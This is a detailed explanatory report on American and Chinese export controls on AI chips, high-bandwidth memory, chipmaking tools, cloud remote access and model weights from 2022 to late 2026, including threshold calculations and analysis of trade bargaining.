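Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's processing parts that use modern transistors. BIS added it because a buyer could otherwise replace one large chip with several small ones. Lowering the TPP threshold alone would also have covered old data centre chips and consumer gaming chips, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

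Sellers had to notify BIS before sending somewhat weaker data centre chips to China, and the government had 25 days to decide whether the sale could go ahead without a full licence. The rule covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Gaming chips needed notification only if their TPP was 4,800 or more, and Nvidia's RTX 4090 was one of the few that reached that level.

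The A800 now required a licence regardless of its connection speed, because its TPP of 4,992 was high enough. Nvidia (2023) named both the A800 and the H800 among the affected products. The rule was due to take effect in November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia to apply it immediately to the company's most powerful data centre chips.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed below the new limits. It performed 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 2,368, just under the notification threshold of 2,400. Its processing area was about 814 square millimetres, so its density was about 2.9, below the other notification threshold of 3.2.

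| Chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB per second) | Performance density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | about 2.9 | Not yet on sale | No licence or notification |

The H20 had only about 15 percent of the H100's processing performance, so it was much worse for training. But Nvidia could give it a fast connection, because BIS had dropped that test, and it could read data from memory faster than the H100. Memory speed often limits how quickly a finished model can answer users, so the H20 was a good chip for running models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip to stay below a threshold but still enable AI work, she would control it "the very next day". Nvidia could still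 legally sell the H20 in China without a licence throughout 2024.

The 2023 rule also added 43 countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, because BIS was worried that Chinese buyers would obtain chips there. The first version had applied only to China and, from January 2023, Macau. Officials would generally refuse licences for countries under an American arms embargo and approve them for the others. In one of CSET's examples, Nvidia could expect permission to supply a French cloud company's data centre in Saudi Arabia, but not one owned by Alibaba, because Alibaba is Chinese.

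For the first time, BIS also based a chip control on the location of a company's headquarters. A Chinese company now needed a licence to obtain controlled chips anywhere in the world, including through a foreign subsidiary. The rule still let Chinese companies rent the same chips from foreign cloud providers. BIS asked for comments on this gap but did not close it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added two Chinese AI chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, and their subsidiaries to the Entity List. It also told chip factories to investigate any order for a design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The purpose, according to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), was to make it harder for Chinese designers to have restricted chips made abroad.

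### The December 2024 rules

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside a processor and supplies it with data. Without it, an AI processor sits idle much of the time. HBM accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip, according to an industry estimate cited by CSIS. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market. Chinese chip designers could still buy HBM in large quantities, even though they could not buy Nvidia's best processors.

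On 2 December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to all of China. Officials would presume denial of a licence for any memory stack whose speed in gigabytes per second, divided by its area in square millimetres, exceeded 3.3. This limit covered every generation after HBM2, which dates from 2016. Sellers could still supply HBM2, but only directly to the final user and not for AI chips. The main target was Huawei, whose AI processors used Samsung's memory. BIS again said that advanced chips and AI would help China develop weapons, and said it also wanted to slow the growth of an independent Chinese chip industry.

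The H20 contained advanced HBM but was not affected, because the new control applied to memory sold separately, not to memory already packaged with a processor.

Much of the package concerned chipmaking. BIS restricted more machines, including some for making HBM. It also restricted equipment for multipatterning, which uses older machines several times on one layer to produce finer details. SMIC had used this method to make the advanced processor in a Huawei phone released in 2023. BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, most of them Chinese, including toolmakers and investment companies. It also warned sellers to check whether a factory for older chips was physically connected to an advanced one. According to CSIS, SMIC had joined two such factories with an overhead track that carried unfinished chips between them.

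Two new foreign direct product rules were the largest legal change. They could apply to a foreign-made chipmaking machine if it contained even one chip made with American equipment. Nearly every modern machine contains one, so the rules could in principle cover almost all the world's chipmaking tools. They also ended a dispute about American toolmakers that had moved production to countries such as Malaysia and shipped to China from there. BIS exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls.

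### "Small yard, high fence"

The Biden administration said it would restrict a few critical technologies very strictly and leave other trade alone, an approach it described as a "small yard" with a "high fence." The phrase is older, but National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan made it official policy in October 2022.

A month earlier Sullivan had said that the United States should no longer aim to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but should keep as large a lead as possible. That goal makes it hard to keep the yard small. A government that wants to stay a couple of generations ahead can raise its thresholds as technology improves, as the United States did for computers in the 1990s, but one that wants the largest possible lead has no reason to. The TPP threshold stayed at 4,800 between 2022 and 2024, while the TPP of Nvidia's best chip rose from 4,992 for the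 A100 to about 15,800 for the H100 and about 36,000 for the B200. So a growing share of new data centre chips would have needed a licence even if BIS had never revised the rule.

By December 2024, the controls covered considerably more than they had two years earlier:

| | October 2022 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Items** | Processors above both the performance and connection-speed thresholds; some chipmaking tools | Processors above either the performance threshold or a combined performance and density threshold; advanced HBM; many more chipmaking tools |
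| **Destinations for chips** | China | China, Macau and 43 other countries |
| **Recipients** | Buyers in China, with extra rules for 28 listed organisations | Also foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and 140 more listed organisations |
| **Foreign-made goods** | Advanced chips and supercomputer parts made with American technology | Also chipmaking tools containing a single chip made with American equipment, unless exempt |

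Chinese companies could still buy most gaming chips, older memory and many tools for making ordinary chips. BIS had expected the 2022 rule to produce 1,700 extra licence applications a year, equal to about 5 percent of all the applications it reviewed in 2019. That figure understates the effect, because companies seldom apply for licences they expect officials to refuse, but it suggests that the first rule covered a small part of American trade.

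The doctrine described the choice of products better than the law's reach abroad. To keep a narrow group of chips from China, BIS had claimed authority over sales in dozens of other countries and over machines that no American company made. In January 2025 the outgoing administration went further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere.

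## Why were chip controls loosened in 2025 and tightened again in 2026?

The Trump administration that took office in January 2025 announced in May that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It had already imposed its own chip restriction, which it dropped within months.

### The H20 and the 15 percent

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip in China, and a few days later said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay under the 2023 limits on processing performance, so the new requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed, connection speed or a combination of the two. Officials said such chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers. AMD's comparable chip, the MI308, also needed a licence.

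In mid-July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had included the H20 in a trade deal with China over magnets, which American carmakers and arms manufacturers were struggling to buy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the restriction a "negotiating chip" in that spring's talks. Commerce also restricted sales of chip design software to China by letter in late May that year, then withdrew the letters in early July.

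In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling these chips in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. The arrangement was legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for a licence application. Nvidia and AMD were best placed to challenge it in court, but they wanted the licences.

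Few H20 sales followed. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia in July to explain alleged security flaws in the chip, and they discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

### Subsidiaries and rare earths

For a long time, a seller could often supply a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List without a licence if BIS had not listed the subsidiary itself. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the licence requirements to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. The rule widened the controls to a large and unknown number of recipients, and sellers had to work out who owned their customers.

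China responded ten days later with further controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. It had required licences for seven of these metals since April 2025, when Trump announced new tariffs. On 9 October it added five more, along with some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. Manufacturers outside China would also need Chinese permission to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the products' value. The equivalent American threshold is usually 25 percent. Chinese officials named the subsidiaries rule as one of the American measures that had provoked them.

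Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff, then met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea on 30 October. The two governments agreed to a truce. BIS suspended the subsidiaries rule for a year from 10 November, and China also suspended its October controls for a year.

When the year ran out, both sides renewed the exchange for two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extends the agency's suspension through 10 January 2027. China extended its pause on the rare-earth controls to the same date while the two governments negotiated a longer trade deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China also extended by two months its suspension of a ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations. Its commerce ministry said this carried out what the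 two sides had agreed in their eighth round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

### The H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds. This was a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20, and faster memory than either. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

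The rule that put this into effect came out on 15 January 2026 and moved license applications for the chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits are just above AMD's MI325X and well below Nvidia's B200, one of the Blackwell chips.

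| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB per second) | Licence policy for buyers in China from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | Presumed denial |

An application gets case-by-case review only if the exporter also meets a set of conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
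- Sales to China will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- The buyer will screen its own customers, and the exporter will give BIS a list of remote users connected with China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
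- An independent American laboratory will test the chips before they leave the country. The laboratory may check a sample from each batch, as the law firm Pillsbury explains.

The first and third conditions stop Nvidia from designing chips only for China, as it did with the A800 and H20. Such a chip has no American sales, so a cap of half its American sales allows no exports to China.

TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the policy covers only exports from the United States, so the chips must enter the country for testing. A proclamation Trump signed on 14 January put a 25 percent tariff on them when they do. The government was now formally taxing an import, which the Constitution allows.

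BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations abroad. An internet company based in Hangzhou could therefore hope to get a licence for H200s in China, but not for its data centre in Malaysia. BIS expected the change to bring only about 100 more licence applications a year, though one application can cover thousands of chips.

### Pressure to tighten

The House of Representatives moved in the opposite direction that same week, passing the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The bill would let BIS control remote access to restricted technology as well as its shipment. Its sponsor, the New York Republican Michael Lawler, argued that renting chips through the cloud gave China an easy way around the controls.

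BIS had helped create this opening with its 2009 advice on rented computing power, which it repeated in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In May 2025, BIS warned that a licence might be necessary if a cloud provider knew its customer was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial training remained legal.

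By contrast, the 31 May 2026 guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries restated a requirement from October 2023. The guidance was needed because the administration had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule without formally removing it. Parts of that rule had written earlier BIS guidance into the regulations, and Morrison Foerster describes a year and a half of uncertainty about whether those parts still applied.

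The Senate had not passed Lawler's bill by November, when a scandal at Nvidia made the issue urgent. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had once led Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. The Justice Department was already criminally investigating Megaspeed, which sold computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that investigators suspected Megaspeed had also diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China.

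These are two different allegations. Diverting the chips would have broken American law, but renting out their computing power from Malaysia was generally legal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a new rule on 16 November, within a week of the resignation. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content, since Congress had been asking for a control on remote access for years and Wiley's lawyers called the rule "long-awaited". *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing its release. BIS seldom tells the public that another department wrote its regulations, and Treasury Secretary Bessent had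 just criticised Commerce for acting too slowly against Megaspeed.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, sets out several changes. It uses "super intelligence" as the official name for AI, a term that a September executive order required federal agencies to adopt.

Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. A company counts as coming from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. Officials review applications case by case.

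"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H200s or 333 B200s. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips, or about 32 million TPP in total. A data centre may thus keep serving small Chinese customers, but a company that wants to train a large model needs several times the permitted amount. The rule adds up the capacity of data centres networked into one system, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites.

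BIS used an older concept, the in-country transfer, rather than declaring computing power itself an export. An in-country transfer includes a change in an item's use or user, even if the item stays in the same foreign country. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents a large block of them to a Chinese company, that change needs a licence even though the chips haven't moved. The requirement applies to whoever holds the chips at that point, including someone who had no part in the original sale. According to Morrison Foerster, it also applies when the chips have been built into a foreign-made server, however small their share of the server's value.

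Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers at this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". Because these restrictions would affect future chip purchases, they will worry operators that plan to expand much more than those that already have all the chips they want. The rule also contains claims that Morrison Foerster considers contestable about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal.

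The data-centre requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows each user. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares Chinese shopping and video companies with many foreign users. It will be hard to police, because the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and the data-centre operator has to establish which of these its customer is using them for.

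Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, regardless of who the buyer's customers are, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. This part of the rule addresses smuggling, which was also part of the Megaspeed allegations.

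Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the seller reports the transactions. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor applies for licences. The exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so an American company still needs a licence before it supplies a Chinese customer with significant computing power from that data centre. But the exemption gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in some fast-growing markets, and BIS does not explain why chips are less likely to be diverted from their data centres.

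**Chip factories.** In January 2025, BIS told factories to presume that any advanced logic chip was a restricted AI chip, after chips that TSMC had made for a Chinese designer turned up in a Huawei AI processor. A factory could overcome the presumption in several ways, for instance if the government had approved the designer or if the finished chip had few enough transistors. The November rule removes some of these options when the designer comes from a country that needs a licence for AI chips. It applies to companies that package and test chips as well as those that make them. BIS wants to see more of what Chinese designers have made in other countries.

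BIS says it will watch for countries that allow companies to evade the rule. It lists possible consequences: import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status in the American export control system, and Entity List designations or temporary export bans for the people and companies involved. Import restrictions are the most unusual of these, because a country that fails to police data centres could lose sales of unrelated goods to the United States.

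The rule also formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The new restrictions apply to fewer countries than the AI Diffusion Rule would have, but they cover renting chips, which earlier American chip controls mostly did not restrict.

### First responses

China objected the next day. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and complained that the United States was claiming jurisdiction over trade between China and other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported. The ministry also said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, so Beijing evidently expected the truce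 to restrain new chip controls.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the meeting was friendly but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Five days later, instead of retaliating, China extended a pause on some of its controls on dual-use exports to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The one-sentence announcement named no products, but it may cover China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, since the pause on that ban was due to end in late November 2026. China had imposed the ban a day after the American memory-chip controls of December 2024.

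Companies reacted faster than governments. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm expects Chinese developers to train more models inside China and run them in foreign data centres. It estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. If that is roughly right, Chinese developers who lose their rented chips have a substantial supply at home, and the rule will slow them less than it would have in 2023.

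### Were the controls bargaining chips?

Critics say the administration treated security controls as things to trade. They argue that a payment to the US Treasury does not change whether a chip helps the Chinese military. They also worry that the trades give China a reason to impose more restrictions of its own. Beijing restricted rare earths in October 2025 and within a month obtained the suspension of a rule it disliked.

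The evidence is close to conclusive for the subsidiaries rule. BIS suspended the rule when China suspended its own measures, and a year later extended the suspension to the date China had chosen. It did not say that listed companies had stopped buying through subsidiaries. On the H20, the critics can quote Lutnick and Bessent. Trump gave another example on the day BIS filed the November rule, when he suggested that Lutnick might have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. "I understand both sides of it," he said, according to ABC News.

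The administration has a serious defence of selling chips to China that does not depend on trade talks. Lutnick and other officials argued in 2025 that if Chinese developers could buy decent American chips, they would keep writing software for those chips, and Huawei would have fewer customers and less money to improve its own. In their view, chips a generation behind the best would keep China dependent without letting it catch up. The January 2026 rule, which caps volume and excludes Blackwell, follows this reasoning fairly closely. But the argument would have applied equally well in April 2025, when the government restricted the much weaker H20. It also assumes that China will accept dependence, which Chinese regulators were trying to avoid when they discouraged H20 purchases.

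The Commerce and Justice departments answered the charge of delay in the Megaspeed case with a timeline. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's police. These steps show that officials were not ignoring the case, but they don't address Bessent's complaint that Commerce took too long to restrict exports to Megaspeed.

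Bargaining also does not easily explain the November rule. A government that cared only about the truce would probably not have issued the rule three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and there is no sign that he offered to withdraw it there. The administration never traded away the main controls either. The TPP threshold is still 4,800, and Blackwell chips still face a presumption of denial. Bargaining explains the suspended controls well, but a scandal and a large majority in the House mattered more for the controls the administration imposed.

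The November rule could still become part of a deal with China. It is an interim rule, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. The American suspension of the subsidiaries rule and the Chinese pause on rare-earth controls both expire on 10 January, and data centres with large Chinese customers have until mid-February to get their licences. American negotiators will therefore be looking for something to offer China just as BIS decides whether to change the rule.

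## Which AI models would a control on weights cover?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended the only general control on model weights that the United States had adopted when it formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. China had proposed such a control a month earlier. Both designs cover only the most advanced models, but they use different tests to identify them and treat open-weight models differently.

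Officials need a test they can apply before a model's weights, also called parameters, leave the country. Two trillion weights at one byte each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

### The American design

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before President Biden left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) combined wider chip controls with a new control on the weights of advanced closed models, which are models whose developers keep the weights private. For chips, BIS sorted the world into three tiers:

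- **Allies.** Companies based in the United States and 18 allied places, including Japan, Germany, Britain and Taiwan, could buy chips there with few restrictions.
- **Embargoed countries.** China, Russia, Iran and about 20 others stayed largely cut off.
- **Everyone else.** India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and more than 100 other countries could buy chips up to a national cap.

The cap for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP (the chip controls' measure of processing performance), or about 50,000 Nvidia H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year did not count towards it, and operators that met security conditions could exceed it. But an American or allied cloud company approved this way could place no more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country.

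The weight control applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). That threshold came from an October 2023 executive order, which had required developers to report training runs above that size. Few if any finished models had exceeded it by January 2025. BIS also used a new foreign direct product rule to claim authority over some models that foreign companies trained abroad on advanced chips. Without the weight control, a company could have avoided the chip caps by training a model in the United States and sending the file to a country that could not buy enough chips to train it. Companies in the allied countries could receive the weights without a licence, but officials would apply a presumption of denial to most other recipients.

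BIS excluded every open-weight model because it judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks at the time. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the strongest open-weight one, since there is little point in withholding a closed model if the buyer can download a better one. The threshold would therefore rise as open-weight models improved, and a Chinese company could have narrowed the American control by publishing the weights of a stronger model.

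Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that it burdened American companies and offended friendly countries by putting them in the second tier. No company ever needed a licence for weights under the rule, so there is no record of how BIS would have applied it.

### China's draft

China has a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to it, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. Xinhua's *Two Ministries Seek Comment on Revising the Export Technology Catalogue* (2026) reproduces their announcement. The proposal would prohibit exports of 14 of the technologies and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Xie and Huang's *Commerce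 Ministry Explains Revision of the Catalogue* (2026).

The ministries have revised the catalogue several times since 2001, and they describe this revision as routine. But in August 2020 they added software that recommends content to users, which gave Beijing a say in whether ByteDance could sell TikTok's algorithm to an American buyer.

The main AI entries, as Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) and the ministries' own explanation set them out, are these:

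| | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Models trained on "important data"; frontier models |
| **Agents** | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Other high-performance agents |
| **Cyber tools** | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws |
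| **Hardware** | | Design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below; advanced packaging; technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |

"Core" and "important" are categories of data, not models, in Chinese data law, and core data is the more sensitive. A small model trained on core data would therefore face a ban, while the strongest model in China would need only a licence if its training data were harmless. *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, confirms that the data tests apply to models of any size.

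The draft treats a model as a frontier model if it meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters; or
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The commerce ministry justified the draft on security grounds, citing the need to keep AI under human control and to stop attackers from getting tools for malicious code. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), gave a more commercial reason, saying that updating the catalogue helps prevent advanced technologies from being "cherry-picked". Cui's reason fits the tests for frontier models better, because a high ranking shows that a model is valuable but not whether it is dangerous.

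Meta's attempt to buy Manus, a developer of AI agents, probably influenced the draft too. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in summer 2025, and Meta agreed that December to buy it for at least $2 billion. China's state planning agency blocked the purchase in April 2026. Rong (2026) argues in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* that the case pushed Beijing towards clearer rules on which technologies companies must not sell abroad.

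Chinese officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to advanced models since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. For ordinary commercial models, the ministries chose an approach much closer to light registration.

A registration requirement took effect on 16 October, before the catalogue was final. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology to a foreign buyer, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. The ministries can require registration in other cases by notice. Companies also had to register exports already in progress.

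According to Yuyuan Tantian, the Chinese model developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered by 22 October and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day that it had completed its registration. Registration only gives the government information about the recipient, the technology, its purpose and the expected price, though *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls it an approval. Companies do not yet need a licence under the new entries.

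Public comments closed on 15 November. The ministries had published no amended draft when Token Runner checked on 28 October, and there were still no reports of a final catalogue in early December.

### Counting computation and parameters

The American rule and the Chinese draft share one number, 10^26 operations. Developers can estimate whether a language model reaches it with a simple formula:

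training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations, about a third of the 10^26 threshold. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, was close to this size. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just enough to require a licence. If its developer stopped a trillion tokens earlier, the total would fall below the threshold, to 9.6 × 10^25, probably with no noticeable loss of ability.

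A country could also train a model above the threshold with fewer chips than the American caps might suggest. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, 50,000 H100s would take about two months to perform 10^26 operations. A middle-tier country that put its whole three-year allowance into one data centre could therefore have trained a model above the threshold at home. With 10,000 chips, the size at which China's draft begins to restrict cluster technology, the same run would take almost ten months.

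The formula counts only the parameters used to process each token. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through a small part of the network, so they can have a huge number of parameters but need relatively little computation. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Training tokens | Operations | At least 10^26? | At least 2 trillion parameters? |
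|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 400 billion | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | No | No |
| Example 2 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Example 3 | 2.8 trillion | 100 billion | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | No | Yes |

The third example shows why the Chinese ministries might want a separate test for size. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *From 1.6 Trillion to 5 Trillion* (2026), a post on the Chinese finance site East Money. It clearly meets the parameter test, but whether it meets the computation test depends on how many parameters it uses for each token. If it used all of them, it would reach 10^26 operations after about six trillion tokens. If it used 100 billion, it would need about 167 trillion tokens.

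But a model's total size is a poor guide to what it can do, and developers can choose that size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, each have 1.6 trillion parameters, well below the limit. A company could avoid the test by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters and training it for longer, much as Nvidia designed chips to stay just below the American performance limits.

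### What computation misses

Training computation has advantages as a test of which models to control. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so it can plan for a licence. Afterwards, its records show the total, which officials can compare with the number of chips the developer had. Within one family of models, more computation usually produces better models.

The relationship between training computation and performance is much looser across developers and years, because training methods improve. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a model that once took 10^26 operations to train could be matched with about 1.25 × 10^25. A control with a fixed threshold would then cover the older model and miss an equally capable new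 one. As chips get cheaper, the same threshold also covers more models with ordinary capabilities.

Distillation weakens the test further, because the new model benefits from computation that someone else paid for, which a count of its own training leaves out. Developers have also learned to improve answers by letting a finished model work longer on each question. That computation happens after training, so it isn't counted either.

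A general measure such as training compute also does not reliably show whether a model poses a particular danger. A small model built for hacking could do more harm than a much larger one that writes advertising copy. China's draft addresses this with separate entries for malicious code and software flaws, which depend on what a technology does. The AI Diffusion Rule had no equivalent for weights, so a closed model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations fell outside the control regardless of its capabilities.

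### Rankings and performance tests

China's third test for frontier models, whether a model ranks among the world's ten best, avoids some of these problems. It is based on results, so it covers even efficient models that use little computation if they rank high enough. It also updates automatically as rankings change. A model in the top ten in October may be fifteenth by spring, and its developer could then export it more freely, provided it met neither of the numerical tests. Officials would have to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue themselves, which the ministries have promised to do, according to Wallstreetcn's *Two Ministries Plan to Prohibit or Restrict Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026).

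A ranking, though, is harder for an exporter to plan around than a number. When a company starts training a model, it cannot know how good its competitors' models will be a year later. A rival's release could also remove the licence requirement overnight without making the Chinese model any less useful to a foreign army.

Public rankings often disagree, and developers can influence them. In April 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model in a popular ranking, where it came second. The public version later came 32nd. A company that wanted to avoid needing a licence could instead enter a weak version, or none at all.

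The draft's entry for AI agents comes closer to testing ability directly. According to Rong, the draft would restrict an agent's planning technology if it can break a task into at least 20 steps with 80 percent accuracy and complete 90 percent of the steps. Other tests cover agents that work in groups of 60 or more and those that can use at least 200 outside tools. Officials could apply these tests to a finished product without knowing how its developer trained it.

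The figures depend heavily on which tasks the tester chooses, and the agents they cover are still rather unreliable. An agent that has a 90 percent chance of completing each step, and cannot retry failed steps, will complete a 20-step task only about 12 percent of the time. An agent can therefore meet the standard on easy office tasks and still fail at most long ones.

Tests of specific dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks, would match the security argument for controls better than either a ranking or a count of operations. But officials can run them only once the model exists, by which time its developer has spent the money and someone may already have stolen the weights. A government could use computation to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which ones need a licence. Neither the AI Diffusion Rule nor the Chinese draft does this. China's criteria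 for frontier models are alternatives, so a model that meets the computation criterion qualifies even if it turns out to be mediocre.

### Published weights

Weights that anyone can already download are outside both designs. The Chinese announcement excludes technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. *America's Great Debate Splits Silicon Valley* (Yue and Lan, 2026) reports that Moonshot had scheduled the release of Kimi K3's weights for 27 July 2026, almost three months before the draft came out. Rong therefore concludes that the new controls will not restrict K3's open version, even though the model exceeds the parameter limit.

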